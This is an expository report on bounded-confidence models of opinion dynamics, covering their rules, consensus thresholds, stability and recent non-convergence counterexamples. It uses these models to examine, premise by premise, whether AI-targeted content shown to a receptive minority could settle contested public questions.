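# Bounded-confidence models as a test of whether AI-targeted content can settle contested public questions

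## Bounded-confidence models and the argument they are used to test

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people change one another's opinions and how this affects opinion across a population. Researchers write down a rule for how one person reacts to others, apply it to hundreds or thousands of simulated people, called agents, and compute where the population's opinions end up. In bounded-confidence models, one family of such rules, an agent moves towards the opinions of others only when those opinions are already close to its own. Rainer Hegselmann, a philosopher, and Ulrich Krause, a mathematician, developed one version. A French group around Guillaume Deffuant and Gérard Weisbuch independently developed the other at about the same time.

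The models are relevant to AI because AI systems now choose much of what people read and watch, and can choose differently for each person. Suppose a population is divided on a public question because most people disregard views far from their own, but a few listen to the other side. If an AI system could identify those few and choose what they see, they might draw the camps together without any change to what everyone else sees. Whether this would work depends on a chain of premises, some of which are easy to miss without seeing how the models run.

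### Opinions as numbers

The European Social Survey asks people to answer, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether European unification should go further or has already gone too far. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a long review of the field, lists this scale among many ways of recording an opinion, from yes/no votes to star ratings for films. Bounded-confidence models mostly use a continuous scale from 0 to 1, on which a survey answer of 7 becomes 0.7.

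Representing an opinion as a number leaves out a great deal, such as the person's reasons and how much the question matters to them. Noorazar, Vixie and colleagues (2019), in *From classical to modern opinion dynamics*, concede that mathematics strips human relations of much of their nuance and complexity. They also count this as a benefit, since nobody could represent such systems in full. Numbers do preserve distance, so a modeller can say that two people's opinions are far apart, that one of them has moved, and that a position exists halfway between them.

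Bounded-confidence models suit only questions where that halfway position means something. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, gives prices, tax rates and economic forecasts as examples, and notes that continuous opinions do not really match a yes-or-no decision. The level of a carbon tax is therefore a good subject for these models, while whether to abolish the death penalty is a worse one unless the number stands for how strongly a person leans one way.

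### The DeGroot rule, and why it agrees too easily

The oldest rule in this line of work is plain averaging. John French proposed an early form in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot stated it generally in 1974. Each person $i$ gives a fixed weight $a_{ij}$ to the opinion of every person $j$, and also some weight to their own. The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. If $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of person $i$ at time $t$, then at the next step

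$$x_i(t+1) = a_{i1}x_1(t) + a_{i2}x_2(t) + \dots + a_{in}x_n(t).$$

A weight of zero means that $i$ ignores $j$'s opinion. Because the weights never change, the opinions after $t$ steps are $A^t$ applied to the starting opinions, where $A$ is the matrix of weights.

Under this rule, agreement is hard to avoid. Hegselmann and Krause state in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002) that a group approaches consensus from every possible starting point if and only if, after enough rounds, any two people both give some weight, directly or through others, to a common third person.

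In an example with five people, A to E, the starting opinions are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. Each person repeatedly averages their own opinion with those of the people next to them in that line, giving each opinion equal weight. All five end up agreeing at about 0.48, even though A and E never hear each other.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied people who start with independent, noisy estimates of a true value and repeatedly average them with their neighbours' estimates. In a large society, everyone converges on the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero as the society grows. Agreement is therefore much easier to reach than accuracy. If everyone keeps consulting a single source, human or artificial, they can still end up agreeing on a wrong value.

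The rule describes public life poorly because it tends to produce universal agreement. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson observed that a very broad class of mathematical models has this result. In a passage that Hegselmann and Krause quote, he asked "what on earth one must assume" to get the two-camp split found in studies of real communities. A DeGroot population can stay divided if it contains subgroups that give each other no weight, but then the modeller has assumed the division and the model does not explain where it came from.

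### The confidence bound and the Hegselmann-Krause rule

Hegselmann and Krause answered Abelson by letting the weights depend on the opinions. Each agent has a confidence bound, written $\varepsilon$, which is the largest difference of opinion at which the agent still takes another agent's view into account. On the 0-to-10 survey card, a bound of 0.2 means that someone who answers 5 listens only to people who answer from 3 to 7.

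In the Hegselmann-Krause (HK) model everyone updates at once:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in I_i(t)} x_j(t), \qquad I_i(t) = \{\, j : |x_i(t) - x_j(t)| \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

At each step, agent $i$ adopts the average opinion of all agents, itself included, whose opinions differ from its own by no more than $\varepsilon$. The model recomputes the set of agents to average over at the next step because opinions have changed.

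Here are the same five people, each with a bound of 0.25:

| Person | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first round, A hears B and moves to 0.1, the average of 0 and 0.2. B hears A and C, which are equally far from it on either side, and stays at 0.2. C hears B but not D, which is 0.4 away, and moves to 0.3. D and E hear each other and both move to 0.9. In the second round, A, B and C are all within 0.2 of each other, and each adopts 0.2. After that nothing moves, because the gap of 0.7 between the two groups is nearly three times the bound.

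In these models, a cluster is a set of agents who have come to hold the same opinion. One large cluster is called consensus, two are called polarisation, and three or more are called fragmentation, so these five people have polarised.

The two rules give different results because of C. Under the DeGroot rule, C passed opinions along from one end of the line to the other. Under the HK rule, C gives D's opinion no weight and moves towards the people C does listen to, so the gap between the camps widens from 0.4 to 0.7, even though the model has no rule that pushes people apart. If all five have a bound of 0.45 instead, they reach consensus at about 0.46 after four updates. This is slightly below their initial average of 0.48 because the HK rule does not in general preserve the average opinion.

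In this example the gap between C and D is wider than the bound from the start. Averaging can also open such a gap where there was none. Suppose five people start at 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, again with a bound of 0.25, so that each is close enough to listen to the next and together they form an unbroken chain. In the first update, the two people at 0 pull the third person down to about 0.19, while the fourth, with one neighbour at an equal distance on each side, stays at 0.5. The distance between the third and fourth is now 0.31, which exceeds the bound and breaks the chain. Hegselmann and Krause show that such a split is permanent. They also show that an unbroken chain at the start guarantees consensus among two, three or four people, but not among five.

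The same thing happens in large populations. Hegselmann and Krause scattered 625 opinions at random between 0 and 1 and ran the rule at several bounds. With a bound of 0.01, 38 distinct opinions remained. With 0.15 the agents ended in two camps, and with 0.25 they all agreed. Camps start to form near the ends of the scale, where agents have neighbours on one side only, so they move inward and cluster a little way from the edge. Agents from the thinner stretches nearby, including some from around the middle, then move toward these clusters until a gap opens in the middle.

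### The Deffuant-Weisbuch rule

Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), replaced the general meeting with chance encounters. In the Deffuant-Weisbuch (DW) model two randomly chosen agents, $i$ and $j$, meet at each step. If their opinions differ by no more than $\varepsilon$, both move:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \mu\,[x_j(t) - x_i(t)], \qquad x_j(t+1) = x_j(t) + \mu\,[x_i(t) - x_j(t)].$$

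The parameter $\mu$, between 0 and 0.5, sets how far the two agents move, and at 0.5 they meet in the middle. If their opinions are too far apart, neither moves; in the paper's words, "they do not even bother to discuss". Deffuant and colleagues suggest lack of understanding, conflicts of interest or social pressure as possible reasons. Because the two agents move by equal amounts in opposite directions, the population's average opinion does not change, as long as everyone has the same bound.

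With the bound still at 0.25 and $\mu$ set to 0.5, the five people always end in three clusters under this rule, compared with two under the HK rule. If A and B meet first, both move to 0.1, and C, at 0.4, is too far from either to interact. If B and C meet first, both move to 0.3, and A is left alone. D and E settle at 0.9 in either case.

If agents take smaller steps, all three can still converge over many meetings. With $\mu$ at 0.1, a meeting between A and B lowers B's opinion only to 0.18, which is still close enough to C's for the two to interact. Starnini and colleagues describe the same effect in large populations, where slow-moving agents in intermediate positions stay there long enough to draw in others who started too far from the centre.

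### How large a shared bound has to be

Researchers usually compare the two models by starting with a large population whose opinions are evenly spread from 0 to 1, giving everyone the same bound, and finding the value at which one dominant cluster replaces two. This threshold is about 0.2 for the HK model and about 0.27 for the DW model. Lorenz (2008) uses the 0.27 figure in *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence*. Below that threshold, the number of large clusters in the DW model is roughly 1 divided by twice the bound, rounded down, so a bound of 0.2 gives two clusters and a bound of 0.1 gives five. Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues call this the "1/2d rule" in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, where $d$ is the bound.

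These thresholds are approximate. Lorenz's survey puts the HK figure at 0.19, from a calculation that divides opinions into 1,001 narrow classes, and reports 0.22 from another calculation with 1,000 classes. An odd number of classes includes one in the exact centre where agents can collect, which may explain part of the difference. Agreement just above 0.19 also requires a very large population with very evenly spread opinions, and takes a very long time.

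Who can talk to whom matters more. Starnini and colleagues report that the HK threshold is 0.2 when the average number of contacts per person grows without limit as the population grows, but 0.5 when that number stays fixed. Living in a larger country does not give people more friends, so the less favourable figure of 0.5 may be the better guide for many real networks.

In the DW model, the bound needed for consensus depends on whether one counts the small groups outside the main cluster. At a bound of 0.27, one main cluster forms instead of two, but small groups remain near the ends of the scale. The bound has to reach 0.5 to include every agent, and Fortunato, in *Universality of the Threshold for Complete Consensus* (2004), found in simulations that this value holds whatever the shape of the social network. Between 0.27 and 0.5, only a small share of agents stays outside the main cluster,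 a few per cent of the population in the runs that Deffuant and colleagues describe. A group that small would seldom swing a referendum, though it may well contain the people who keep a dispute alive.

In the HK model, a larger bound does not always bring a population closer to agreement. Lorenz (2006), in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, described how lowering the bound past the threshold first produces polarisation, but consensus can then return at still lower bounds, after very long running times. In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) concluded that his 2002 paper had been wrong to show smooth transitions. The transitions are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic", and for some starting positions a consensus breaks down when everyone becomes more open. To find every such case, he had to use exact fractions instead of ordinary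 computer arithmetic, because even the slightest rounding error could hide one.

The assumption that starting opinions are evenly spread may be the most important limitation in applying these models to public disputes. Nearly every study that Lorenz surveyed in 2007 made it. The five people in the table have a bound of 0.25, well above the HK threshold, but they still polarise because nobody starts between 0.4 and 0.8. A contested question may well have similarly few people in the middle, in which case a bound above the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.27 would not guarantee consensus.

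### The argument in six premises

So far everyone has had the same bound. Deffuant and colleagues said in their first paper that there was no reason to suppose real openness was constant across a population, and Weisbuch and colleagues went on to mix agents with large and small bounds, usually called open-minded and closed-minded agents. They reported that a few open-minded agents seemed enough to bring everyone together in the long run, and in the next section of the same paper they restricted that result to bounds that do not change. An argument about AI-targeted content grows quite naturally out of this finding. Spelled out, it needs six premises:

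1. People respond only to opinions near their own.
2. A small group responds to a wider range of opinions, and an AI system can find it.
3. Content that the system selects moves the opinions of that group.
4. The group in turn moves everyone else.
5. The outcome lasts.
6. The content leaves people's openness itself unchanged.

If all six hold, an AI system could settle a contested question through targeted exposure, which means changing what selected people see while leaving everyone else's content unchanged.

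Premise 1 is the claim that the confidence bound holds for people, so views beyond some distance from a person's own have no effect on them, neither attracting them nor driving them further away. This is stronger than the familiar observation that people prefer to hear from those who agree with them.

Premise 2 combines the claim that some people are more open to persuasion than others with the claim that an AI system can tell who they are. The first may well be true even if the second is false. In a simulation, the modeller sets each agent's bound and therefore knows it. An AI system has to infer openness from what people do, and it may mistake curiosity or politeness for a willingness to be persuaded. In this report, "open-minded agents" are therefore simulated people whose bounds are known to be large, and the "receptive group" is the real people whom a system has judged to be open-minded,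 rightly or wrongly.

Premise 3 assumes that selected content affects a reader the way another person's opinion affects an agent. The argument then depends mostly on premise 4. Only the receptive group sees anything new, so any effect on the wider public must come from spillover, in which people who were shown the content change the opinions of people who weren't. If the receptive group changes its mind without influencing anyone else, the public question stays as contested as before.

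The basic models produce lasting outcomes, the subject of premise 5, almost automatically. Once the five people reach 0.2 and 0.9, the HK rule keeps them there permanently, because it does not include events such as a scandal, an election or the arrival of a new generation of voters.

Premise 6 is the easiest to overlook because $\varepsilon$ is a constant in the basic equations, but there are reasons to doubt that it would stay constant in people. Weisbuch and colleagues interpret the bound as either openness of character or uncertainty. If it is uncertainty, a person who grows surer with every exchange of views also becomes harder to influence. Li, Luo and Porter (2023), in *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds*, study the case in which a successful compromise makes two agents more receptive to each other and a failed one makes them less so. Persuasive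 content from an AI system could conceivably make people more or less open.

### What follows from the premises, and whether they are true

A modeller writes four of the six premises into a bounded-confidence model as assumptions: people respond only to opinions near their own, a known minority responds more widely, content moves this minority, and openness stays fixed. Running the model tests whether the other two premises follow, that the minority moves everyone else and that the result lasts.

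If open-minded agents failed to bring the camps together even in a simulation that grants all four assumptions, the argument would be seriously weakened, because it would have failed in conditions more favourable than any real system will meet. If they succeeded, the simulation would show only that the argument is internally consistent, and perhaps how many open-minded agents it needs and how long the process takes, all assuming that people resemble the agents.

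Bounded-confidence models produce camps like the ones we see, but other rules do too, so the resemblance is not evidence for confidence bounds either. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen kept DeGroot's averaging, set no limit on how distant an opinion a person may hear, and let each person remain partly attached to the opinion they started with. In a four-person example of theirs, which Hegselmann and Krause reproduce, people who start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 on a longer scale finish in two camps, at 60, 60, 75 and 75. In such a population, there would be no minority with unusually wide bounds for an AI system to find. Content chosen to bridge the gap would not change people's attachment to their starting opinions, which causes the division.

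Li and colleagues defend this kind of modelling by arguing that it forces researchers to state their assumptions and the relations between them clearly. They add that models of opinion dynamics need checking against data. The sixth premise illustrates both points. Anyone who writes down the HK rule has to decide whether $\varepsilon$ carries a time index, and so has to notice that fixed openness is an assumption. But we can't learn from runs with a fixed $\varepsilon$ whether a person who has spent a month reading what an AI system chose for them is as willing to hear the other side as before. To find out, someone has to measure the person's openness at the start and end of the month.

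## What it means for a contested question to be stable

Premise 5 holds that the outcome of targeted exposure lasts. But people who call a public question stable, or settled, can mean at least four things by it:

1. Opinions have stopped moving.
2. The spread of opinion has shrunk.
3. The outcome returns after a disturbance, such as a scandal or the arrival of new voters.
4. Individual people hold steady, and not just the overall distribution of opinion.

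A population can pass one of these tests and fail another. The five people who started at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, each with a bound of 0.25, settled permanently into camps at 0.2 and 0.9. The standard deviation of their opinions fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34, but the gap between the camps grew from 0.4 to 0.7, so whether the spread shrank depends on how one measures it. Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *On Krause's multi-agent consensus model with state-dependent connectivity (Extended version)*, note that the variance of opinions, and therefore the standard deviation, can occasionally rise under the HK rule.

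A population at rest may also be easy to disturb. Suppose 100 people are at 0.35 and 100 at 0.65, all with a bound of 0.25. The camps are 0.3 apart, too far to influence each other, so nobody moves. If one person then joins at 0.5, within range of both, each camp moves towards the newcomer by about 0.0015 in the first round and slightly less in each later one. After 19 rounds the camps are close enough to influence each other, and in the twentieth all 201 people adopt 0.5. The consensus remains even if the newcomer then leaves. A lasting effect from a temporary push is called hysteresis, and it also occurs in populations of language models.

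Blondel and colleagues count a resting state as stable if a newcomer with very little weight can change it only very little. When everyone has the same bound $\varepsilon$, two camps with $m$ people in the smaller and $M$ in the larger pass this test if the distance between them exceeds

$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{m}{M}\right).$$

A newcomer who hears both camps moves to their joint average, which lies nearer the larger camp. If the smaller camp is out of range from there, the newcomer joins the larger one and no longer connects the two. Two equal camps with a bound of 0.25 need to be 0.5 apart to be stable, so a gap of 0.3 is too small. With 180 people on one side and 20 on the other, the required gap drops to 0.28, so 0.3 is enough. In simulations of large, evenly spread populations, camps usually end up slightly more than two bounds apart, too far for anyone with the common bound to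 hear both.

One of the last two meanings can hold without the other, as *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) shows. In its model, a few stubborn agents, who might represent parties or media outlets, disagree with one another and never change their opinions. Everyone else moves part of the way towards whomever they meet, with no confidence bound. Ordinary people's opinions then fluctuate for ever, because chance meetings keep pulling them in different directions. Only the probability that a given person holds a given opinion settles down. If people fluctuate more or less independently, repeated polls of a large population would find about the same distribution of opinions even though individuals kept changing their minds.

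The argument about AI-targeted content depends on at least the second and third meanings of stability. Two hostile camps that never move are at rest, but their dispute is not settled, and an outcome that the next scandal undoes has not lasted in any useful sense. Most of the mathematics, however, concerns the first meaning, and until October 2026 many researchers expected bounded-confidence models to always be stable in that sense.

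### Why equal bounds bring opinions to rest

When everyone has the same bound, the HK rule brings opinions to a complete stop after finitely many rounds. Blondel and colleagues' short proof starts from the fact that no one's opinion overtakes another's, because a person with a lower opinion listens to a set of people that also lies lower. The lowest opinion never falls, because it is replaced by an average of opinions that are no lower, and it cannot rise past the highest, so it approaches a limit. The people who approach that limit eventually all hear one another and nobody else. In the next round they compute the same average and stop. The same argument then applies to the people who remain.

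Koglin, Lindner and colleagues (2026) report in *Ordinal Hegselmann-Krause Systems*, citing earlier work, that the number of rounds needed to reach stability grows at most in proportion to the cube of the number of people, and that some populations need a number of rounds proportional to the square of the number of people.

This proof fails when people have different bounds. Suppose three people start at 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, where the first has a bound of 0.8 and the other two have bounds of 0.05. The first person hears everyone and moves to 0.5, overtaking the second. The other two hear nobody else and never move. The first person then moves to 0.6, 0.633 and 0.644, covering two thirds of the remaining distance to 0.65 each time but never reaching it. Opinions here still converge, meaning that each one gets and stays as close as one likes to a fixed value, which for practical purposes is as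 good as stopping.

Jan Lorenz, whose simulations of mixed populations had suggested that differing bounds can help consensus, conjectured that opinions always converge in this way. Mirtabatabaei and Bullo (2011), in *Opinion Dynamics in Heterogeneous Networks*, made the same conjecture and proposed smaller conjectures that might lead to a proof. All 1,000 of their simulations of the HK rule converged, with opinions drawn evenly from 0 to 1 and bounds drawn evenly from 0 to 0.3.

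The first counterexamples, in early October 2026, concerned the smaller conjectures. Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin (2026), in *Non-freezing of the proximity digraph and non-pseudostable convergence*, described seven agents whose opinions converge although who listens to whom never stops changing. The middle agent's two neighbours alternate between just inside and just outside its range, each time a sixth as far from the edge as before, so it hears them every second round forever. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, found the example when the three mathematicians asked it whether who listens to whom must eventually stop changing.

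### Six agents who never settle

About two weeks later, Etesami and Touri (2026), in *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge*, disproved the main conjecture for the HK rule. Building on the earlier examples, and using ChatGPT and Claude to refine their own, they found six agents who repeat the same ten steps for ever:

| Agent | Starting opinion | Confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
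| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | about 0.139 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| 5 | about 0.861 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.001 |

Agents 1 and 6 have confidence bounds so small that no other agent ever falls within them, so they stay at the ends of the scale. The opinions are symmetric around 0.5, mirrored agents have equal bounds, and the HK rule preserves this symmetry. We therefore only need to follow agent 2, with opinion $g$, and agent 3, with opinion $b$. Agents 5 and 4 are always at $1-g$ and $1-b$, respectively.

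The cycle depends on two conditions, one of which is whether agent 3 hears agent 5, on the far side of the scale. Agent 3 always hears itself and agents 1, 2 and 4, and it hears agent 5 whenever $b + g$ is at least 0.41. When it does, the five opinions it averages add up to exactly 2, because the mirror-image pairs cancel, and agent 3 moves to their average, 0.4. Otherwise it moves to $(1+g)/4$, which is much nearer its own end of the scale.

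The other switch is whether agent 2 hears agent 3, which happens when $b - g$ is at most 0.25. Agent 2 then moves to $(b+g)/3$. Otherwise, agent 2 hears only agent 1 and itself, and its opinion halves.

| Step | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Does 3 hear 5? | Does 2 hear 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 0.400 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.400 | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.400 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.400 | yes | no |
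| 4 | 0.009 | 0.400 | no | no |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.252 | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.086 | 0.251 | no | yes |
| 7 | 0.112 | 0.271 | no | yes |
| 8 | 0.128 | 0.278 | no | yes |
| 9 | 0.135 | 0.282 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.400 | yes | no |

At first agent 2 hears only the extremist at 0 and drifts towards it. Agent 5 drifts towards the other extremist at the same pace, and at step 4 it moves out of agent 3's range. Agent 3 has now lost its most distant contact, so it drops from 0.4 to about 0.25. That is close enough for agent 2 to hear, so agent 2 starts to move back towards the centre, and agent 5 does the same on its side. By step 9 agent 5 is within agent 3's range again. Agent 3 jumps back to 0.4, too far away for agent 2 to hear, and the cycle repeats.

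Someone who surveyed these six agents at different moments would see polarisation come and go without any outside event. The gap between the two open-minded agents in the middle is 0.2 for the first half of the cycle, then widens to about 0.5 and closes again.

The cycle fails the first test of stability, yet it passes a version of the third. If agent 2 starts at $z$ instead of exactly the right value, with agent 5 mirroring it, ten steps later it is at

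$$\frac{2161}{15552} + \frac{z}{1024},$$

so each turn of the cycle divides any error by 1,024. Etesami and Touri show that this works for every $z$ from 0.139 to 0.14. In a note added to their own paper, Hegarty and colleagues point out that the failure to converge also survives small changes to all the starting opinions, so it does not depend on perfect symmetry.

Larger disturbances can end the cycle, depending on when they come. The same six agents, with the same bounds, would not move at all if they started evenly spaced at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Pushing agents 2 and 5 towards the centre by 0.012 at step 0 is enough to bring the group to that arrangement. The push puts agent 3 within agent 2's range while agent 3 is still at 0.4, and agent 2 then climbs towards 0.2 instead of falling. The same push two steps later only delays the cycle by one step. Someone who wanted to stop the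 cycle would have to know what stage it had reached as well as whom to influence.

### Why no cycle has just two steps

Before they found the ten-step cycle, Etesami and Touri tried to prove that opinions always converge. They did prove that no HK population on a single scale can alternate forever between two states, whatever its confidence bounds.

Suppose one could. Let Ann be a member who moves the furthest in each step, and call that distance $\Delta$. Say she moves up by $\Delta$ on the first step and back down by $\Delta$ on the second. On the first step, her range moves up with her and nobody moves further than she does, so people can leave her range only at the bottom and enter it only at the top.

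The contradiction comes from the people Ann hears in both states. In the first state, she moves to the average of everyone she hears, which is her upper position. The people she is about to stop hearing are all below that average, so the average without them is no lower. In the second state, the average of everyone she hears is her lower position. The people she has just started hearing are all above it, so the average without them is no higher. The people she hears both times must therefore fall by at least $\Delta$ on average during the first step. But nobody falls by more than $\Delta$, and Ann, who is in this group because she always hears herself, rises during that step. The group's average therefore falls by less than $\Delta$, which makes the two-step cycle impossible.

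### Larger groups and several questions at once

In the HK model, a listener's confidence bound determines which agents' opinions it averages. Mirtabatabaei and Bullo also studied a bounded-influence model, in which the bound is the speaker's reach, which can differ between agents, and each agent averages the opinions of everyone whose reach includes it. This model may better describe a broadcaster or a popular account, whose audience depends more on its own reach than on how open each follower is.

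Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin (2026), in *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics*, showed at the end of October that bounded influence does not guarantee convergence either. In their example, 53 agents start in five clusters and approach a cycle of 55 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 found this example too, after many failed prompts and a suggestion from the mathematicians to look at clusters of different sizes. Three of the clusters stay fixed while the other two, with 32 and 4 agents, keep moving forever, so most of the population never settles. When opinions are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the largest cluster's opinion swings between about 0.37 and 0.48.

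For roughly the first 45 steps, the two moving clusters drift slowly in the same direction and get a little closer. Then the smaller one comes within reach of another group and jumps away, and both fall back in about ten steps. Anyone who saw only the first phase would probably conclude that the two groups were gradually converging. If each step stood for a month, a full cycle would take more than four and a half years.

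The example still works after small changes to every starting opinion and every bound, so a cycle is possible among 53 agents who all differ from one another. This makes it much more relevant to real populations, where no two people are likely to have exactly the same opinion or bound.

People usually hold opinions on several questions, and this makes shorter cycles possible. Proskurnikov and Zabarianska (2026), in *Cycles of Arbitrary Period in Multidimensional Heterogeneous Hegselmann–Krause Dynamics*, give an example with three questions, where the distance between two people is the sum of their differences on each. Four people stay at (0, 0, 0), (9, 0, 0), (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 9), with bounds of 2. A fifth, with a bound of 10.5, starts at (1, 1, 1). The other four are at distances of 3, 10, 10 and 10, so the fifth person hears them all and moves to the average, (2, 2, 2). The distances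 are now 6, 11, 11 and 11. Only the person at (0, 0, 0) is still in range, so the fifth person averages with that one and returns to (1, 1, 1).

Proskurnikov and Zabarianska obtain cycles of any length, from two steps up, by moving the four fixed positions. Their construction needs at least three questions and fails if distance is measured as ordinary straight-line distance. They also prove that four or fewer people can never cycle. It is still unknown whether five people can cycle on a single question.

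### How common such cycles are

Nobody knows how often opinions fail to converge in large or randomly chosen populations. Hegarty and colleagues list this as an open question, but argue that the probability must be above zero for any reasonable way of choosing a population at random, because the examples of non-convergence still hold after small changes. The probability could still be tiny, since Mirtabatabaei and Bullo found no cycles in 1,000 simulations, which suggests a rate below about 0.3 per cent for populations drawn the way they drew them.

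Those simulations may have drawn their bounds in the wrong way for the argument about AI. Their largest bound was 0.3, whereas the open-minded agents in the six-agent cycle have bounds of 0.59. The simulations could have produced that cycle only in a scaled-down form, with all six opinions within about half of the scale. Etesami and Touri's population has immovable people at the ends and very open-minded ones in the middle, which is roughly the mixture the AI argument relies on. A more useful test would draw many large populations of that kind and count how many never settle. Until someone runs that test, it seems reasonable to treat cycles in such populations as a real possibility but not the expected outcome.

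Another reason for caution is that everyone in these examples revises their opinion at the same instant, which real people do not do. In the DW model, random pairs meet one after another instead. *Convergence of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2024) proves that opinions in this model converge with probability one, whatever mixture of bounds the agents have. Any two agents end up either in agreement or at least as far apart as the larger of their two bounds.

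Simultaneous updating may therefore sustain the cycles, but the DW model also replaces group averaging with meetings between two people, which could explain the difference instead. Koglin and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of timing. Their agents share a common bound, and each adopts an opinion held by someone in range, chosen by its rank, such as the median or the third highest. Under some of these rules, a population may never come to rest if everyone updates at once, but it comes to rest with probability one if a single randomly chosen agent updates at a time. Neither result covers the HK rule with different bounds and staggered updates, which would be the most informative case for understanding the six-agent cycle.

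A guarantee that opinions will eventually settle can also be of little practical use, because settling may take longer than the people in a dispute will live. Koglin and colleagues found cases where the number of random updates needed grows exponentially with the number of agents. Chen and colleagues showed that convergence in the DW model can be arbitrarily slow for some starting opinions when agents move less than halfway towards each other.

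### When the distribution holds still and people do not

The fourth meaning of stability matters most for anyone who judges an AI system by opinion polls. Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, modelled a population whose members each receive content from a recommendation system. The opinion of a user at step $k$ changes according to

$$x_{k+1} = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_k + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u_k,$$

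where $x_0$ is the user's starting opinion, $u_k$ is the opinion expressed in the recommended content, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the user holds on to the starting and current opinions. There is no confidence bound, so even very distant content has an effect. The system cannot observe opinions. It records only a reward, such as clicks, which is higher when the content is closer to what the user already thinks. It keeps repeating the item that has earned the most so far, and at fixed intervals it tries a random new one.

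The effect is easiest to see if the system picks one random item for each user at the start and never tries another. Each user then ends up at a weighted average of their starting opinion, with weight $w = \alpha/(1-\beta)$, and the opinion in that item, with weight $1-w$. Suppose the starting opinions and the recommended items follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The final distribution is again a bell curve around the same centre, with standard deviation

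$$\sigma\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2},$$

while the typical change in an individual's opinion (the square root of the average squared change) is $(1-w)\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Three values of $w$ give very different pictures:

| Weight on the starting opinion | Final standard deviation | Typical individual change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\sigma$ | 0 |
| 0.5 | $0.71\sigma$ | $0.71\sigma$ |
| 0 | $\sigma$ | $1.41\sigma$ |

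In the first row the content has no effect on anyone. In the last row every user has adopted whatever opinion the system happened to show them, and what they believed before no longer predicts what they believe now. The overall distribution is the same in both. A poll of a new sample each year could not distinguish the two cases, but a panel survey, which returns to the same people, would.

An operator therefore can't use flat polls to show that a system leaves opinion alone. A narrower distribution wouldn't prove that people had persuaded one another, either. In the middle row, opinion becomes noticeably less spread out, so the population passes the second test of stability, although nobody in the model has heard from anyone else. Lanzetti and colleagues left out influence between users, so their model can't be used to study spillover.

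They also ran simulations in which the system tried new content every 1 to 21 steps. When users had little attachment to their starting opinions, the settings that produced the largest individual changes tended to change the overall distribution least. This pattern weakened as attachment grew. How much individual opinions can change while poll results stay flat therefore depends on how attached people are to their starting opinions, and a poll that surveys each person only once can't measure that attachment either.

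## What an open-minded minority does to everyone else

Premise 4 is that the receptive group shifts everyone else's opinions. A modeller can test this without including an AI system, by giving some agents larger bounds than others and recording where the closed-minded agents' opinions end up.

When two agents have different bounds, one can influence the other without being influenced in return. Suppose an agent at 0.3 with a bound of 0.4 meets an agent at 0.6 with a bound of 0.2. The open-minded agent moves towards 0.6, while the closed-minded agent stays put. A large bound makes an agent easier to move but doesn't help it move others. It can influence a closed-minded agent only once their opinions are within that agent's smaller bound.

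### Two groups that agree only when mixed

Lorenz gave 500 agents a bound of 0.11 and another 500 a bound of 0.22. Both are well below 0.27, which a DW population needs for consensus when all agents have the same bound. Starting from the same opinions, 1,000 agents who all had the smaller bound ended in four large clusters, and 1,000 who all had the larger bound ended in two. The mixed population gathered in one large cluster near the centre, except for small groups close to the ends of the scale.

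To see why, Lorenz repeated the run with an infinitely large population and tracked the share in each of 100 narrow opinion classes. After 50 steps there were two large groups, one on each side, and a small cluster of closed-minded agents in the middle. These agents were still there because the side groups' opinions were too far from their own to influence them. Open-minded agents who started in the middle had already joined one side or the other.

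The small central cluster then began to attract the open-minded members of both side groups, whose bounds were wide enough to include it. As they moved inwards, they stayed close enough to their closed-minded neighbours to bring them along, and the two sides slowly merged in the centre. The merger needs both kinds of agent, because a bound of 0.22 for everyone would leave nobody in the middle, and the middle would be too far away to influence the side groups if everyone had a bound of 0.11.

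The HK model can produce the same effect. Lorenz mixed 150 agents who had a bound of 0.11 with 150 who had a bound of 0.19, and they quickly reached consensus. Populations of that size did not reach consensus when all the agents had a bound of 0.11 or when all had a bound of 0.19.

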